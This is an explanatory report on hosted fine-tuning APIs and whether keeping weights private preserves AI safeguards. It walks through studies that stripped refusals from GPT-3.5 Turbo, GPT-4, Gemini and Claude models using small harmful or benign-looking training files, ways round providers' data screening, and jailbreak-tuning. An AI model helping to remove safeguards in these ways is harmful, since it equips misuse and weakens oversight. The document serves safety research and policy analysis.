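# Hosted fine-tuning and the safety gap between closed and open-weight AI models

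## What is hosted fine-tuning, and why were private weights expected to preserve safeguards?

Hosted fine-tuning is a service in which a company that runs an AI model trains it further on a customer's data. The training happens on the company's own machines, and the customer uses the changed model over a network without receiving a copy. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have all offered the service, mainly to businesses that want a model to keep to a house style or produce output in a fixed format. It matters for safety because it lets outsiders change a model that stays private, whereas debates about releasing AI models usually assume that outsiders can change a model only if it is published.

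### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces in response to a given input. The developer sets these weights through training, which means running many examples through the model and adjusting the numbers bit by bit until the outputs improve. The NTIA, the US agency that studied the release of model weights under a 2023 executive order, describes weights as encoding what a model has learned.

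Fine-tuning is more training, but it starts from a finished model and needs only a small fraction of the data and computing power. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure down compactly. Each example i in the training file has a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), a user message uᵢ and a target response aᵢ. If θ stands for the weights at the start, training looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

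Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the model, with its changed weights, assigns to the target response. Training shifts the weights until the responses in the file become likely. The sum includes only the examples in the file, so it has no term for the model's other previous behavior.

Doing this has traditionally required access to the model's weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes open-weight from closed models in the usual way. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through an interface that the developer controls. For software, that interface is an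 API (application programming interface), through which the customer's program sends a request and gets an answer back.

### One job from start to finish

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* shows how a hosted job works, on a platform that the company is winding down and has closed to new users. Its example teaches a model to look up the weather. The customer uploads a file of sample conversations, each pairing a user's question with the response the customer would like. The customer then creates a job, naming the base model, the file and the training method, and OpenAI uses the file to update the model's weights. The job's settings determine how many passes to make over the data, how many examples to process at once, and how large each adjustment should be. In the guide's sample record, the job takes about 15 minutes.

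When a fine-tuning job finishes, the customer receives an identifier for the new model and uses it in later requests in place of an ordinary OpenAI model's name. The changed weights stay on OpenAI's machines. Before deployment, OpenAI tests the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illicit acts, and blocks the model if too many test examples fail in any one category.

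Hosted fine-tuning is cheap. *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, OpenAI's August 2023 announcement of the service for that model, gives an example in which three training passes through a file of 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $2.40.

A customer following Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* can pick gemini-3.5-flash as the base model, set the number of passes, scale the learning rate, and choose an "adapter size", which affects how many parameters the job trains. The job returns an endpoint, a network address at which Google serves the tuned model. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the technical reference for tuning jobs, includes a field for a storage folder to receive the job's outputs, but that field is available only for open source models, so a customer who tunes Gemini gets an endpoint rather than files. For one of its own deployment types,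 Microsoft says that the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model and can delete it at any time, but cannot download it.

So the result is private in two directions. Other customers cannot use it, and the customer who paid for it cannot take it away.

### Safeguards inside the model and around it

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts protections against misuse into four kinds. A developer can limit what a model knows, for instance by leaving documents on biological weapons out of its training data, or train it to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also add controls around the model, such as filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs, and decide who gets access. The first two protections are built into the weights, while the other two depend on the host's software and its dealings with customers, and work only as long as requests pass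 through the host.

For hosted fine-tuning, this difference of location matters more than the fourfold list. The same weights that produce a recipe or a line of code also produce refusals, so nobody can isolate the refusals and lock them, and a training run that shifts those weights can change all of these behaviours at once. Qi and colleagues give several reasons why refusals tend to suffer. Large neural networks have enough capacity to fit almost any data, so a customer can train new behaviour into the model. Training on new material can also make a network lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Helpfulness and harmlessness are also in tension, so a file of purely helpful answers can make a model less cautious even when the file's author means no harm. These effects are less surprising given the formula above, because if the customer's file contains no refusals,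 no term in the sum rewards the model for keeping them.

The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, a 2026 explainer for policy readers, describes refusal training as a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge that remains in the weights. Fine-tuning that removes this layer therefore does not usually have to teach the model anything dangerous. Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start is a stronger safeguard, though further training can put some of it back.

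A filter is a separate program from the model being fine-tuned, often a model with its own weights, so a customer's job does not train it. Fine-tuning also leaves request logs and rules about who may open an account unchanged. These safeguards belong to the service rather than the model, and Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* lists content filtering, safety evaluation of fine-tuned models and abuse monitoring as features of the service. Hosts that offer fine-tuning add data screening, which checks the training data before or during a job. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, it ran customers' files through two automated systems to "preserve the default model's safety features". Use monitoring covers customers' later requests and the model's answers. Revocation is the power to withdraw a fine-tuned model or close an account.

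A filter may miss harmful output from a fine-tuned model even if fine-tuning doesn't change the filter itself. Its designers may have built and tested it for a model that refused most bad requests on its own.

### Structured access

The policy idea behind keeping models on the host's machines is called structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, built by technical and often bureaucratic means. Shevlane compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order, where customers get the benefit of the machine but the laboratory keeps it and screens the orders.

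The scheme combines use controls with modification and reproduction controls. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, and under which conditions. Some are built into the software, such as training the model to behave safely, and others are procedural, such as vetting customers or banning those who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from altering the system, or building another version of it, in ways that bypass the use controls. Without them, there would be little point in training a model to behave safely, because users could retrain it.

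Shevlane's case for hosting rests on a model being both information and a tool. A developer that shares the file cannot restrict it to good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get nothing out of it or find substitute code online and get everything. Hosting separates the tool from the information, so a developer can allow certain uses without handing over the file. Shevlane argues that it also protects better against unauthorised changes, because the user "has no local copy of the software to modify".

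Shevlane's chapter also mentions OpenAI's plans to let customers fine-tune GPT-3, and suggests that a developer could still permit modification at arm's length, vetting each proposal on safety and ethical grounds. Structured access as first defined thus allowed hosted fine-tuning, provided the host could tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

### The argument from private weights

In most later writing that condition dropped out, and a simpler line of reasoning took its place. Laid out in steps it runs:

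1. People remove a model's safeguards by altering its weights.
2. Only someone who holds the weights can alter them.
3. Developers of closed models do not hand over the weights.
4. Therefore the safeguards of a closed model stay in force.

Few sources state this argument outright, but several state parts of it. In a comment to the NTIA, OpenAI (2024) explained that makers of open models may be unable to rely on safeguards around the model because a user "who possesses the model weights" can often remove them. Dombrowski and colleagues go further and hold that threats from modifying weights "apply exclusively to open-weight models", since users of closed models cannot access the weights. The Counterfactual lists "non-modifiable" among the properties of closed models and says that users cannot fine-tune the safeguards away.

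The first premise is slightly too strong, because users can get around a refusal with a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak, without changing any weights. The Counterfactual fairly replies in a footnote that a jailbreak circumvents a safeguard without removing it. The premise is close enough to true for trained refusals.

Hosted fine-tuning makes the second premise false. The customer in the weather example neither holds the weights nor can read them, yet the customer's file determined how they changed. A fine-tuning API sells the ability to change the weights without handing them over. Premise 3 stays true throughout. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private while Qi and colleagues, as ordinary customers, largely removed the model's refusals.

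In hosted fine-tuning, only the host alters the weights in the strict sense, since its machines run the job, but it does so on a customer's instructions. Keeping the weights private therefore preserves the safeguards only if, roughly, the host carries out no change that would disable them, which is Shevlane's condition again. Whether that condition holds depends on how good the data screening and the tests of finished models are, not on whether the weights are secret. OpenAI seems to have understood this from the start, at least in practice, since a company that believed premise 2 would have had no reason to screen customers' files to protect the model's safety features.

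People working on AI policy also knew about this exception. The NTIA acknowledged that users can circumvent some safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them through APIs, but maintained that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) present tampering as an additional threat to open-weight models, but note in a footnote that several of the papers they cite demonstrated it through fine-tuning APIs. Dombrowski and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues, but two paragraphs later they limit the threat to open-weight models.

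None of this affects the safeguards around the model, because they never depended on premise 2. Filters and monitoring stop working when someone runs a copy of the model on machines the host does not control, but a fine-tuning customer has no copy. Every request to the altered model still goes to the host, which can filter, record or refuse it. OpenAI's comment to the NTIA includes an example of how this control helps, though it involves ordinary use and not fine-tuned models. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the hackers could have used downloaded weights on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

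Keeping the weights private also lets a developer withdraw a model after release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies keep working whatever the developer decides. A provider can withdraw a customer's hosted fine-tuned model just as OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. OpenAI has told its remaining fine-tuning customers that their models will stay available only until it retires their base models.

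### Two meanings of "safety gap"

The phrase "safety gap" has two uses that are easy to confuse. Dombrowski and colleagues use it for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model with them removed. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests. For example, a hypothetical model with 80% accuracy and 10% compliance would score 0.08. If removing its safeguards raised compliance to 90% without changing its accuracy, it would score 0.72, a gap of 0.64.

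The other use compares closed models with open-weight ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports one such comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, while the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test.

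From here on, "safety gap" has the second meaning, the difference in protection against misuse between a closed model and an open-weight one. A customer who fine-tunes away a closed model's refusals opens the first kind of gap in that model and narrows the second. The second gap narrows more if the closed model's protection came mostly from its refusals, and less if it came mostly from filters, monitoring and account rules, which the customer could not retrain.

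## Which powers does a fine-tuning API give an attacker, and which does it withhold?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can do whatever their hardware and skill allow. A customer of a fine-tuning API can do some of the same things freely, others only within limits the host sets, and the rest not at all. The table compares what an attacker (a person who wants help that the safeguards should prevent) can do with each kind of access.

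| Power | Weights in hand | Closed model behind a fine-tuning API | Closed model by prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the training data | Yes, any data | Yes, within size limits and subject to data screening | No, but can put examples in a prompt |
| Choose the training settings | All of them | A few | No |
| Decide how long to train, and train again | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Choose the objective | Any | From the host's menu | No |
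| Edit weights and activations directly | Yes | No | No |
| Remove outside filters | Yes | No | No |
| Use the model unobserved | Yes | No | No |
| Keep the model permanently | Yes | No | No |
| Pass the model on | Yes, as a file | Access only, through the customer's account | Access only, through the user's account |
| Get computing power and training code | Must find their own | Host supplies both | Host runs the model |
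| Start from a strong model | Any open-weight model | Closed models that the host opens to tuning | Any model the host sells |

Roughly, a host that offers fine-tuning gives up a good deal of control over how its model behaves but keeps almost all control over where the model runs.

### Training data

Hosts give users almost complete control over the training data, because fine-tuning would be of no use to customers without it. Whoever writes the training file decides which behaviour the model moves towards. A user who can only write prompts can also show the model examples, but these affect a single conversation and don't change the weights.

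The limits on dataset size are generous. OpenAI asks for at least 10 examples in a supervised fine-tuning job and recommends starting with 50. As of December 2025, Google Cloud accepted up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models, in a file of up to 1 GB, with up to 131,072 tokens per example.

Caps like these would hardly hinder an attacker who only wants to remove refusals. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) judged that removing safeguards was likely to be extremely cheap and to require no hard-to-find data. They were less sure about attackers who want to teach a model dangerous knowledge it lacks. Some of that knowledge is public, but some may be practical know-how that is not on the internet.

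Data screening is the restriction aimed at attackers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, an automated process must approve both the training file and the test file, which the customer can then reuse without waiting again. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, stops a job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer which categories of harm it found and does not charge for the job. As of November 2026, Google Cloud's overview of Gemini tuning does not mention data screening, though Google may still screen data. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded safety mitigations on Google's service. When a person trains a downloaded model at home, nobody screens the data.

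### Training settings

OpenAI's fine-tuning API lets customers set the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the batch size, according to *Create fine-tuning job*, the API reference as of August 2026. People often say that fine-tuning APIs withhold the training settings, and for a while OpenAI's withheld the last two. In *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, an undated thread on the company's developer forum, a user complains that the guide describes three settings while the API reference lists only the number of passes. The reply was that the others "are now handled internally". Customers could set the learning rate and batch size again by the time of a later thread, *Hyperparameters documentations*, written about a month before OpenAI was due to shut its older fine-tuning service.

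What these settings do is easiest to see in a single training step. The software takes a batch of B examples, works out how each weight would have to change to make the target responses likelier, and moves the weights a little in that direction. In its simplest form:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, which falls as the target response becomes more likely. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the formula subtracts it. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The settings matter to an attacker because they control how far the weights move. If the weights move too little, the model keeps refusing, and if they move too far, it may lose the abilities the attacker wants.

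Google's list differs slightly from OpenAI's, as does the rest of what the two companies document:

| | OpenAI (2026) | Google, for Gemini (December 2025 to November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in a supervised job | Number of passes, batch size, learning-rate multiplier | Number of passes, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier |
| Objectives on offer | Supervised examples, preferences, rewards | Supervised examples, preferences, rewards |
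| Data limits | At least 10 examples in a supervised job, at most 50,000 in a reward-based one | At most 10 million text examples in a supervised job |
| Training an already tuned model again | Yes | Yes |
| Safety checks described | Automated data screening, test of the finished model | None in the tuning overview |
| What the customer gets | A model identifier | An endpoint in the customer's own cloud project |

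Amazon has offered fine-tuning of one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, through its Bedrock service. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed this as supervised fine-tuning with safety mitigations in place, but its entry does not cover settings or data limits.

Both OpenAI and Google offer a learning-rate multiplier, which scales the host's default rate. Google Cloud lets customers set the rate directly only for open source models. Customers can still reach a wide range of rates by scaling the default up or down, unless the host caps the multiplier tightly.

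A fine-tuning API does withhold control over the training method. Someone with the weights can pick any training algorithm, retrain every weight or only certain layers, and vary the learning rate during training. A hosted job usually trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used alongside the original weights. In the common low-rank version, if W is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model replaces W with W + UV, where U is a tall, narrow table and V a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If U has eight columns and V has eight rows, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. Google's permitted adapter sizes for Gemini 2.5 Flash (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) presumably refer to the width of U, and the maximum for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.

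Training so few numbers still seems to be enough to change a model substantially. Chan and colleagues cite a test on GPT-3 in which the method cut the trainable numbers by a factor of about 10,000 and appeared to perform as well as training all of them. The method includes nothing that specifically protects refusals from being changed.

### Length of training and repeated jobs

The number of training steps follows from settings that OpenAI's customers already control. If N is the number of examples, E the number of passes and B the batch size, the job takes

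E × N / B

steps. In OpenAI's sample weather job, ten examples, ten passes and a batch size of one make 100 steps. The customer does not have to settle for the end result either, because OpenAI also keeps a checkpoint (a usable copy of the model as it stood partway through) for each of the last three passes.

A customer can also start a new job from a model that an earlier job produced. Google, which calls this continuous tuning, lets a customer follow a supervised job with a reward-based one. An attacker can therefore test the tuned model, see what went wrong, and train it again. Someone with the weights can do this as often as their hardware allows, with nobody watching. On a hosted service, each attempt costs money, goes through whatever checks the host runs, and adds to the host's records.

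Some services limit the amount of training, but these limits seem intended more to prevent overloaded machines and surprise bills than to prevent misuse. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a quota on simultaneous jobs. Every project can run at least one, and customers can ask for more. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that the service pauses a job when its total cost reaches $5,000, after which the customer may resume it with no further cost limit. By contrast, when a customer pauses a reward-based job on OpenAI's platform, OpenAI saves a snapshot of the model and screens it for safety before the customer can use it.

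### Choice of objective

Training adjusts a model to raise or lower a quantity called the objective. In supervised fine-tuning, the objective is the probability of responses the customer has already written. This suits an attacker who has examples of the behaviour they want. It is less useful to an attacker who can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

Reward-based training (usually called reinforcement learning) removes the need for written answers. The model produces several responses y to each prompt x, a grader gives each a score R(x, y), and the training software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to raise is the average score,

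J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from p(y | x; θ)

where E means the average over many prompts and responses. The customer chooses R. OpenAI offers graders that compare a response with a reference text, ask another model for a score, or run the customer's own Python script, and customers can combine several into one score. Google Cloud allows up to 16 reward functions at once, which may include the customer's own code or a web service that the customer runs. A host that wants to know what a reward-based job is for therefore has to look at the scoring rule as well as the prompts.

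Reward-based training has a limit that comes from the technique, not the host. It can strengthen something the model does occasionally, but OpenAI warns that it cannot get started on a task at which the model never succeeds, because there is no good attempt to reinforce.

Preference tuning sits between these methods. The customer supplies pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. OpenAI's version also lets the customer set beta, which controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the original model.

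Someone who has the weights can train the model towards any objective they can compute, rather than choosing from the options a fine-tuning API offers. That objective can use quantities measured inside the network, which a hosted customer never sees.

### Direct editing

Training changes weights indirectly, through examples or scores. Someone who has the weights file can also edit the weights directly, or alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer. They might look for a pattern of activations that accompanies refusals and suppress it without any training. They can also calculate which changes to a prompt would make a desired answer more likely, which makes the search for jailbreaks much more efficient.

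Separately trained models can also be combined. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers merged a model trained on a language with another trained on a task, producing a model that could do the task in that language. An attacker could use this to divide the work among several people, each training one part.

A fine-tuning API allows none of this, because the customer can only exchange text with the finished model. It is unclear how much protection this gives, since ordinary training may achieve some of the same results less directly.

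### Filters and unobserved use

Anyone who downloads a model can choose not to run its filters, a step that Casper and colleagues call trivial. A customer of a hosted model can't do this, so an attacker who has trained away the model's refusals still has to get each request and answer past any filters the host applies.

The developer also cannot monitor a model that runs on a private machine. A fine-tuning customer reveals more to the host than someone who only writes prompts, because the host receives their requests and also a file that shows what they wanted the model to learn. In OpenAI's examples, the identifier sent with every request contains the name of the base model, the customer's organisation and a code. If a harmful answer comes to light, the host can trace it to the fine-tuning job and, if it has kept them, to the training data and settings. These records help only if somebody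 checks them, and they deter an attacker using a false identity less than they deter an established business.

### Keeping the model and passing it on

A host can revoke a tuned model, which nobody can do with downloaded weights. An attacker whose account is closed loses the tuned model but still has the training file, and could try to repeat the job with another account or host. That would take more time and money, but perhaps not much of the original work would have to be redone.

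The attacker also keeps the tuned model's answers and could train an open-weight model on them, which would carry some of the tuned model's behaviour out of the host's reach. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2023, researchers disagreed about how well this works. Some had found that training a small model on a larger one's answers improved it drastically at low cost, while others held that it made the small model's answers look better but did little for their quality or accuracy.

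Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether an attacker can pass on the model itself. With an open-weight model, only one person needs the skill to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can download the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

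Hosted services let customers share access to a tuned model but not the model itself. OpenAI's API includes commands for granting and withdrawing permission to use a tuned checkpoint. A customer could also let strangers use a tuned model through a website, but every request would still reach the host under that customer's account, and the host could cut off all of them by closing the account.

### What the host supplies

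In every comparison so far, having the weights has been better for an attacker, but fine-tuning through an API also has advantages. In 2023, Chan and colleagues described several in an appendix comparing it with fine-tuning a downloaded model. They found hosted fine-tuning more beginner-friendly in many ways. The host provided the computing power and training code, the customer only had to learn a few commands, and the price was low.

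In exchange, the customer gave up flexibility. Customers often did not know which training method the host used and, according to the appendix, could not modify it. OpenAI did not disclose whether it trained all of a model's weights or only some. The host could also filter the training data or stop supporting older models. Chan and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning a downloadable model was generally more powerful, with more potential for both benefit and harm.

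That conclusion still holds, but several of the reasons for it have weakened. Customers can now adjust a handful of settings. Hosts have also disclosed more about their methods. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* explains that its service uses low-rank approximation to train a smaller subset of parameters. The most important change is in the training objectives available. Chan and colleagues expected people with few resources to stick to supervised training, because the reinforcement methods of the time were much more complex and needed expensive datasets and several stages of preparation. OpenAI and Google have since offered reward-based training as a hosted product. OpenAI's guide says customers need not manage the infrastructure themselves, and Google Cloud says a typical dataset contains dozens to a few hundred prompts.

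How much a provider's machinery helps attackers depends on what they would otherwise have to run themselves. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 470 GB before training starts, far more than a home computer's graphics card can hold. But attackers can rent larger machines, and researchers keep lowering the requirements. One method that Chan and colleagues describe stores the weights at lower precision and trains only an adapter, which cuts the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Hosting therefore saves attackers money and effort, but for most open-weight models it probably doesn't let them do anything they couldn't do before. Using a hosted model also costs money. From Gemini 3 onwards, requests to a tuned model cost 1.5 times as much as requests to its base model, according to Google Cloud's *About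 reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

A better base model would be a more serious advantage, because an attacker cannot rent one elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If hosts let customers fine-tune their strongest models, an attacker who removed the refusals would have a more capable assistant than any they could download.

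Hosts do not always let customers fine-tune their leading models. A November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Anthropic's leading model and GPT-5 as OpenAI's, but customers could tune only the much older Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini at OpenAI. Google, however, offered supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time. An attacker would have had little reason to tune Claude 3 Haiku under a host's monitoring when anyone could download a recent open-weight model such as GLM-4.6.

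## What have attacks through fine-tuning APIs achieved?

Researchers have removed most refusals from closed models by controlling little more than the training data. Two academic groups did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023, when the only setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. A third group did it in 2025 to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, even though the hosts of the OpenAI and Anthropic models were screening training files by then. The attacks cost little, and most of the tuned models tested for general ability kept it. But all three groups only scored answers to test questions, and none established what an attacker could have done with the answers or how long the host would have kept supplying them.

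### Ten training examples

Qi and colleagues ran the same test on a closed model and an open-weight one. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo as customers of OpenAI's API, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small model from Meta, with access to its weights. They used standard training methods for both, so the attack on Llama did not rely on anything that only a holder of the weights can do, such as editing them directly.

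To measure harm, the researchers collected 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid, such as writing malware or running a scam. None of these requests appeared in the training data. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model did what the request asked without reservation. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5.

Using one language model to grade another may not be reliable, so four of the researchers graded 400 responses themselves. They agreed with GPT-4 only moderately on the exact grade, but they agreed well on whether a response was harmful at all, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

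| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 harmful examples | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. On Llama, ten examples came to just five training steps.

The second row doesn't show that the closed model was the easier target, because the two models differ in size and original safety training, and their ranking depends on the measure. Qi and colleagues also tested both models on a public set of 520 harmful instructions, using a cruder scoring method that checks responses for stock refusal phrases. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo responded without such a phrase to 85.0% of the instructions, and Llama to 95.6%. On either measure, both models lost most of their refusals,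 and keeping the weights private gave GPT-3.5 Turbo no visible advantage.

In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief on the same experiments, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) made the stronger claim that getting around the safeguards inside a model is just as easy and affordable when the model is closed. The results support this claim for trained refusals. They also noted that they had never trained the models on the specific tasks the models later helped with, so the knowledge was presumably already in the models.

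OpenAI was screening training files at the time, but as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, none of their jobs were flagged. The screen was probably too lenient. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of their 100 harmful training requests and 21 of the matching answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when given the text of the usage policy, so OpenAI already had the technology for a much stricter check.

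Even a stricter check would not have caught everything. Qi and colleagues also built a set of ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful, and GPT-4 flagged none of them. Training on that set raised the harmfulness rate from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Customers with no bad intentions could also raise the rate by accident. One pass over a popular public dataset of ordinary instructions raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and training on another such dataset raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%.

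The same experiments included two defences that a host could apply without reading customers' files more closely. The first was to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. This cut the rate after 100 harmful examples from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. The second was to test the finished model before letting anyone use it, as OpenAI now does. The researchers produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that looked nearly safe on the 330 requests, with a rate of 4.2%, but the rate reached 63.3% when they used the model in a way the test did not cover.

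### GPT-4

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4, a more capable model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, would hold on to its refusals better. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train refusals. The public could not yet fine-tune GPT-4, but the researchers were working with OpenAI on a red-teaming exercise, an attack that the target agrees to in order to learn its weaknesses.

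Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and estimated that repeating the whole process would cost under $245. Most of that would pay people to write prompts. The training itself would cost about $63, a figure extrapolated from the price of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

The measure was simpler than Qi and colleagues'. One researcher ran 59 prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of service, and another, working blind, judged whether each response was harmful. A response that helped the user but also tried to dissuade them still counted as harmful. The original GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 4 of the 59 prompts (6.8%), and the fine-tuned version to 56 (94.9%). The four prompts that the original answered were mild, including requests for tax advice and for an article promoting gambling.

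The 94.9% figure probably overstates the attack's success, because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 harder prompts on topics such as malware and theft. The fine-tuned GPT-4 answered ten and refused six. It answered those six too in a longer conversation, while the original model kept refusing. Fine-tuning had weakened GPT-4's refusals enough for prompting to overcome those that remained.

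### Tighter screening

After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began filtering out some harmful training prompts. This made the attack harder, although the researchers' own training examples still passed. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) reports that OpenAI's filter by then blocked openly harmful training files for GPT-4 but let harmless-looking ones through. Fine-tuning on those files raised GPT-4's average harmfulness grade on 520 test requests from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

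In 2025, a group retried the methods of *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* and of Qi and colleagues and found that they no longer worked against the screening then in place. The early studies therefore do not show whether a host that screens its customers' files is still vulnerable to attacks through fine-tuning.

### Jailbreak-tuning

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the strongest models that three leading companies let customers fine-tune. The group, mostly from the nonprofit research institute FAR.AI, presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

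Murphy and colleagues tested five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4), three Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and Claude 3 Haiku, the only Anthropic model available for fine-tuning, through Amazon's Bedrock service. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro only partially because of their budget. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but according to Murphy and colleagues, Google's cloud service did not. The safety mitigations that the Future of Life Institute recorded there in November 2025 were therefore either added later or something other than data screening.

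In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker fine-tunes the model to be unusually susceptible to one particular jailbreak prompt, then uses that prompt when asking for help. The main fine-tuning jobs each included 100 harmful examples.

Fine-tuning jobs on the closed models cost about $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Jobs on open-weight models took about 15 minutes on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. These times aren't directly comparable, because the open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, have only about 8 billion parameters each, and a hosted job may include waiting time and the host's own checks. None of these figures would put off a determined attacker. Murphy and colleagues say that turning GPT-4.1 into a helpful-only model, one that complies with nearly all requests, took ten minutes of a person's work and less than an hour in all.

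They measured harm with StrongREJECT, a published test of 60 prompts in six categories of harmful behaviour. A grading model, here GPT-4o mini, first checks whether the tested model refused. If not, it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a five-point scale. The test combines these into a score between 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, and 1, for the most useful answer possible. A model that agrees to help but offers only generalities therefore gets a low score.

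Before tuning, the models refused almost everything. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a February interim report on the project, gives a highest score of 0.06 among the unmodified models it covered. After the most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning, models from all three companies scored 0.8 or more. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 when trained on the same harmful material without the jailbreak, so the design of the training data mattered a good deal.

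Several well-known jailbreak prompts, tried without any fine-tuning, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Anyone who can type a prompt can try a jailbreak, so this comparison helps show how much a fine-tuning API adds for an attacker. It may understate what prompts can do, because Murphy and colleagues ran each one once, while the inventors of some of these jailbreaks recommend repeating them until one attempt succeeds. Still, the difference is wide enough that fine-tuning access probably gave the attacker a real advantage.

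In several cases, the newer model was more vulnerable than the older one. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more vulnerable than Gemini 1.5 Flash.

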